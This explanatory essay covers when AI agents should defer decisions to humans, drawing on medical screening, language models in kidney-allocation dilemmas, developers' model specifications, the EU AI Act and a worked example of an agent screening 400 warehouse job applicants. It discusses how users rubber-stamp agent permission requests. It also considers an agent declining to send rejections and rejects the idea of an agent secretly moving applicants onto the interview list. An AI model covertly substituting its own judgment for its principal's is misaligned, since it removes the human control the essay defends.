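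Some of the best results come from medicine. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind and other institutions tested a system that decides whether to rely on an AI's reading of a scan or pass it to clinicians. On past British breast screening data, the system produced 25 per cent fewer false alarms than the usual procedure, in which two specialists read each scan and a third may settle disagreements. It missed no more cancers and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66 per cent.

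Cancer screening suits the method because later tests usually reveal whether a woman had cancer. An employer never finds out how well the people it rejected would have done the job, so software trained on its records can learn to predict when recruiters would disagree with it, but not whether the software or the recruiters would be right.

Deferral also depends on the software's own estimate of *p*. If the software mistakes a customer for someone else, that estimate may not reflect the error or trigger a deferral, so the customer needs a way to start a review herself.

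### Whether language models admit indecision

A language model that could recognise and flag hard cases might not need special training to defer. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested this with moral choices that earlier researchers had put to people. The choices are between two patients who need the only available kidney and who differ in age, how much they drink and how many dependants they have.

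The models tested were from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They rarely flipped a coin when they had that option instead of choosing a patient. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so more often than the others, but still much less often than people. Wording the option differently, such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", made little difference.

The models also gave much the same answers when the researchers repeated the questions. People departed from the most common choice in 17 per cent of their answers, compared with 0.2 to about 6 per cent for the models. A popular way of estimating a model's uncertainty is to ask it the same question many times and treat agreement between its answers as confidence. With answers this consistent, a model could seem sure about the cases on which people disagree.

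Training helped only partly. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on the choices of 132 people. None of these models had flipped the coin before training. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60 per cent of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they still chose a patient in more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had been undecided.

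Newer models may behave differently. The experiment also gave models no way to hand the decision to somebody else, which was the most relevant option. A model that flips a coin settles the case without anyone considering it further, so the results are better evidence about hesitation than about deferral.

The deferral rule is also limited in choices like these. If there is no agreed right answer, *p* and *q* have no clear meaning, and a human's judgment may be no more settled than a machine's. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the American public about who should receive a kidney. Six lacked confidence in their judgments, and four changed their minds during the interview. Even so, 17 wanted AI to be used cautiously, with significant human oversight.

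These views are consistent if the reason for deferring is that people have the authority to decide, not that they decide more accurately. A society may want people who can be held accountable to choose between patients, even if they find the choice hard. In the United States, a national transplant network sets the policy for allocating kidneys. A model that found a gap in that policy would do better to refer the question to the network than to whichever doctor is on duty, because patients' chances of getting a kidney might otherwise depend on one doctor's opinion of drinkers.

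### What developers ask of their models

Many companies now build agents on general-purpose models, so the rules that developers write for those models affect many kinds of decisions. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its GPT models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address.

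Several examples in OpenAI's Model Spec concern when an AI should ask a person. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an agent that pays invoices automatically but checks with the user first if the bank details have changed. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes a user who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse and now wants a chocolate cake. GPT should ask whether this is a deliberate exception. Placing the order without comment and flatly refusing both violate the Spec.

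*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an OpenAI passage about a user who may later regret sending an angry email. OpenAI says GPT can raise that possibility, but should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

In all these examples, the user pays the invoice, eats the cake or may regret sending the email, so asking the user leaves the decision with the person it mainly affects. But when a bank or an employer uses the agent, the decision mainly affects someone else, and the user's approval gives that person no say in it.

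The Spec does protect other people in some ways. Under the value of care, GPT should attend to the circumstances of people its work affects (Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026)). It also needs "explicit and specific permission" before causing side effects that harm others more than social norms allow. In August 2026 this rule was still at the Spec's highest level, which no instruction in a conversation can override, but the October edition moved it to a level that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although it may make little practical difference if users could already authorise such effects.

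Even at the highest level, a rule about side effects would be of limited use to a job applicant whom an agent rejects. If an employer tells the agent to send rejections, the rejections are what the employer asked for, not a side effect.

The new edition also added a section on human oversight, at the highest level. GPT must cooperate with authorised people who monitor, correct, pause or shut it down, even when it is confident that they are wrong. This is important for keeping AI under human control, but it doesn't protect an applicant's interest in having a human decide their case. An agent that its owner can stop at any moment may still reject hundreds of applications that no person has considered.

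Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution*, is the company's final authority on how its mainline Claude models should behave. The January 2026 edition says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time during a long task, and advises Claude to keep working where it can, for example by making choices that are easy to reverse. It adds that pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action. This is close to the deferral rule, since *L* is large when nobody can undo an error.

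Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, the businesses that build on it and users. It should be considerate towards everyone else and not harm or deceive them on a client's behalf. An applicant can therefore expect honesty from Claude, but she can't instruct it to get a manager. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that their models do not yet always behave as these documents describe.

The AI companies' rules that come closest to a right to a human decision apply to their customers. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review, including employment, credit, housing, insurance and law enforcement. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review certain high-risk outputs, including hiring decisions, before they become final. That requirement applies only where the output reaches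 consumers, and it is unclear whether an employer's private ranking of applicants meets that condition.

These policies could protect people in countries without a law like Article 22, but they are contracts between a developer and its customers. A rejected applicant probably doesn't know which model the employer used and cannot enforce the policy herself. The developer would have to notice the breach and be willing to cut off a paying customer.

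### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act imposes stricter duties on riskier uses of AI. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

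High-risk uses include screening job applicants, scoring consumers' creditworthiness and deciding who receives public benefits. Article 14 was due to apply to them from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to decide each case. An employer could comply by giving a trained recruiter the power to reverse any rejection, even if she examined only a sample of them. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. They make a real decision, but only about whether the system has identified the right person.

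A rejected applicant would still need Article 22 of the GDPR to demand that a person look at her case. The AI Act could make that demand more useful, because a recruiter can't do much with a system that doesn't let them see or change the result.

If an employer uses a general-purpose agent that wasn't sold for recruitment to screen applicants, the employer can count as the system's provider under the Act. It would then have to meet Article 14's design requirements itself.

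### Users who approve almost everything

Escalating a decision to a human protects people only if that human considers the request. In early 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Some users surely approve requests without reading them, although careful users of a good agent would also approve most requests.

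An agent that asks for permission less often can be safer, provided it still asks about risky actions, because frequent requests make careless approval more likely. Suppose an agent asks a user for permission 200 times a day, and one of the requests would delete important data. Reading them all would take 50 minutes at 15 seconds each. If the user gets tired and properly reads only a quarter of them, she has a 25 per cent chance of catching the harmful one. If a filter instead approves the routine requests and passes on ten, she can read them all properly. Even if the filter wrongly approves the harmful request one time in ten, her chance of catching it rises to 90 per cent.

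Some developers now let AI agents act without asking permission, within set limits. Anthropic found that confining Claude Code to a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer where it can do little damage, reduced permission requests by 84 per cent in the company's own use. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents. Users define in advance what the agents may do alone, and the agents' actions then go through a separate check. OpenAI presents this as a way to "keep important decisions" in the user's hands.

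As users gain experience, they also seem to move from approving each step an AI agent takes to watching for problems. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often.

This way of working suits programming, where a user can usually restore yesterday's version of a file. It suits decisions about people less well. If a manager notices a problem only after the agent has sent the rejections, some applicants may already have accepted worse jobs. A filter designed to catch dangerous commands might also let the rejections through, treating each one as a routine email.

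### An agent told to reject applicants

Suppose a warehouse company in Germany has 400 applicants for a shift supervisor job and can interview 20. A manager tells an AI agent to screen the applications and send the rejections. The agent ranks the applicants, writes 380 letters and displays the prompt "Send 380 rejections?" The manager glances at the top 20 names and clicks yes.

The agent asked its user, the manager, before doing something hard to undo, and she had the authority to approve it. But no human decided any applicant's case. The manager knew nothing about the 380 people she rejected, so her approval fails the test that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied to Uber's reviewers. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers. The company would need one of the article's exceptions, and even then an applicant could probably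 demand that a person reconsider the rejection.

The manager cannot waive that claim for the applicants. Her approval settles only whether the company wants the letters to go out.

A better agent would arrange the work so that the manager could decide. It might find that 240 of the 380 applicants lack a forklift licence that the job requires. She could confirm each of these in about 20 seconds, which is enough for a meaningful check because there is only one fact to look at. That would take 80 minutes. The other 140 have the licence and differ in experience. At five minutes each, they would take 11 hours and 40 minutes, for a total of 13 hours. The agent could show her each application before its own recommendation, so that she forms a view first.

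The agent should also hold back some of the invitations, because this company has only 20 interview places. If the agent fills all of them on the first day, the manager can no longer act on anything she finds in the remaining files. An insurer's software doesn't have this problem when it can approve one patient's care without refusing anyone else's.

The manager might not want to spend 13 hours on this and might tell the agent to send the letters anyway. The agent should then explain the legal problem, offer to prepare the files, and openly decline to send the rejections unless an exception applies. OpenAI's rules give this refusal some support, since Mowshowitz reports that the new Spec puts more emphasis on violations of law when it describes the purpose of its highest level. But the agent should not secretly move people onto the interview list. That would replace the manager's judgment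 with the agent's, and the applicants would still not have had a human decision.

Where no law requires human involvement, the agent has less reason to refuse. It can still make sure the letters are true. "Our hiring team has carefully considered your application" would deceive 380 people. A more honest letter would read: "Software assessed your application and we have not selected you for interview. If you reply within two weeks, a manager will look at it."

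An AI agent cannot make the manager read the files. She could open all 140 and reject them in four minutes, and the agent could do little more than record how long she took. It can make it easier for a person to decide, and harder to claim falsely that a person did. Only the company, or a regulator or court with power over it, can ensure that a person makes the decision.

### Which person should get the case

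An agent that hands over a case also has to hand it to someone in particular. Its user is the obvious choice, but may be the wrong one, depending on why a human decision matters. In the warehouse example, suppose the agent is unsure about 60 of the rejections and that 5 per cent of the 380 rejected applicants would ask for a review, at 15 minutes each. The different grounds for a human decision then call for different designs:

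| Ground | What the agent does | Who should get the case | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Defers when a person is likelier to be right | Whoever judges these cases best | 5 hours for 60 files |
| Contestability | Offers every rejected applicant a review | Someone who can reverse the rejection and did not make it | Nearly 5 hours for 19 reviews |
| Answerability | Prepares files and leaves every rejection to a person | A named manager who can defend the reasons | 13 hours for 380 files |
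| Recognition | Leaves both the rejection and the letter to a person | Someone with a duty to the applicant and the power to change the result | About 18 hours, with two minutes to write to each of the 140 |

If the goal is accuracy, the best person to review a file may be an experienced shift supervisor rather than the manager using the agent. The agent should pass on only the files where that supervisor is likely to do better than the agent. This design can leave the agent's confident mistakes uncorrected, so it does not satisfy the other grounds for a human decision.

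For a decision to be contestable, an applicant needs to be able to start a review herself, because she may know why the agent was confident but wrong. The reviewer should be able to offer her an interview, so the company has to keep an interview place free until the deadline for objections passes. A second program could check whether an applicant really lacks a forklift licence, leaving the reviewer more time for applicants who argue that the company misjudged their experience.

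Satisfying the claim to individual judgment may not require a human decision-maker. If someone has a two-year gap in her career, the agent could ask her about it and reconsider its ranking based on her answer. This escalates the question to the affected person, which developers' rules seldom cover because they focus on asking users.

Recognition is the most demanding ground, since it requires somebody to consider what each rejection means for the applicant and then tell her. It is also weaker here than in the case of the insurer that promised a member that doctors would decide about her care. The company has made no such promise to 400 strangers, most of whom have applied elsewhere. It would have much more reason to spend the 18 hours if it were dismissing 140 employees. It would also have more reason if most warehouses in the region used the same agent, because a low ranking could then keep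 someone out of work for months.

For an ordinary vacancy, deferring the 60 uncertain files and reviewing the 19 objections would probably treat applicants fairly, if the law allowed it. Doing both takes nearly 10 hours, only about three fewer than having the manager decide every rejection, so an employer with similar numbers has little to gain from keeping people out of the decision.
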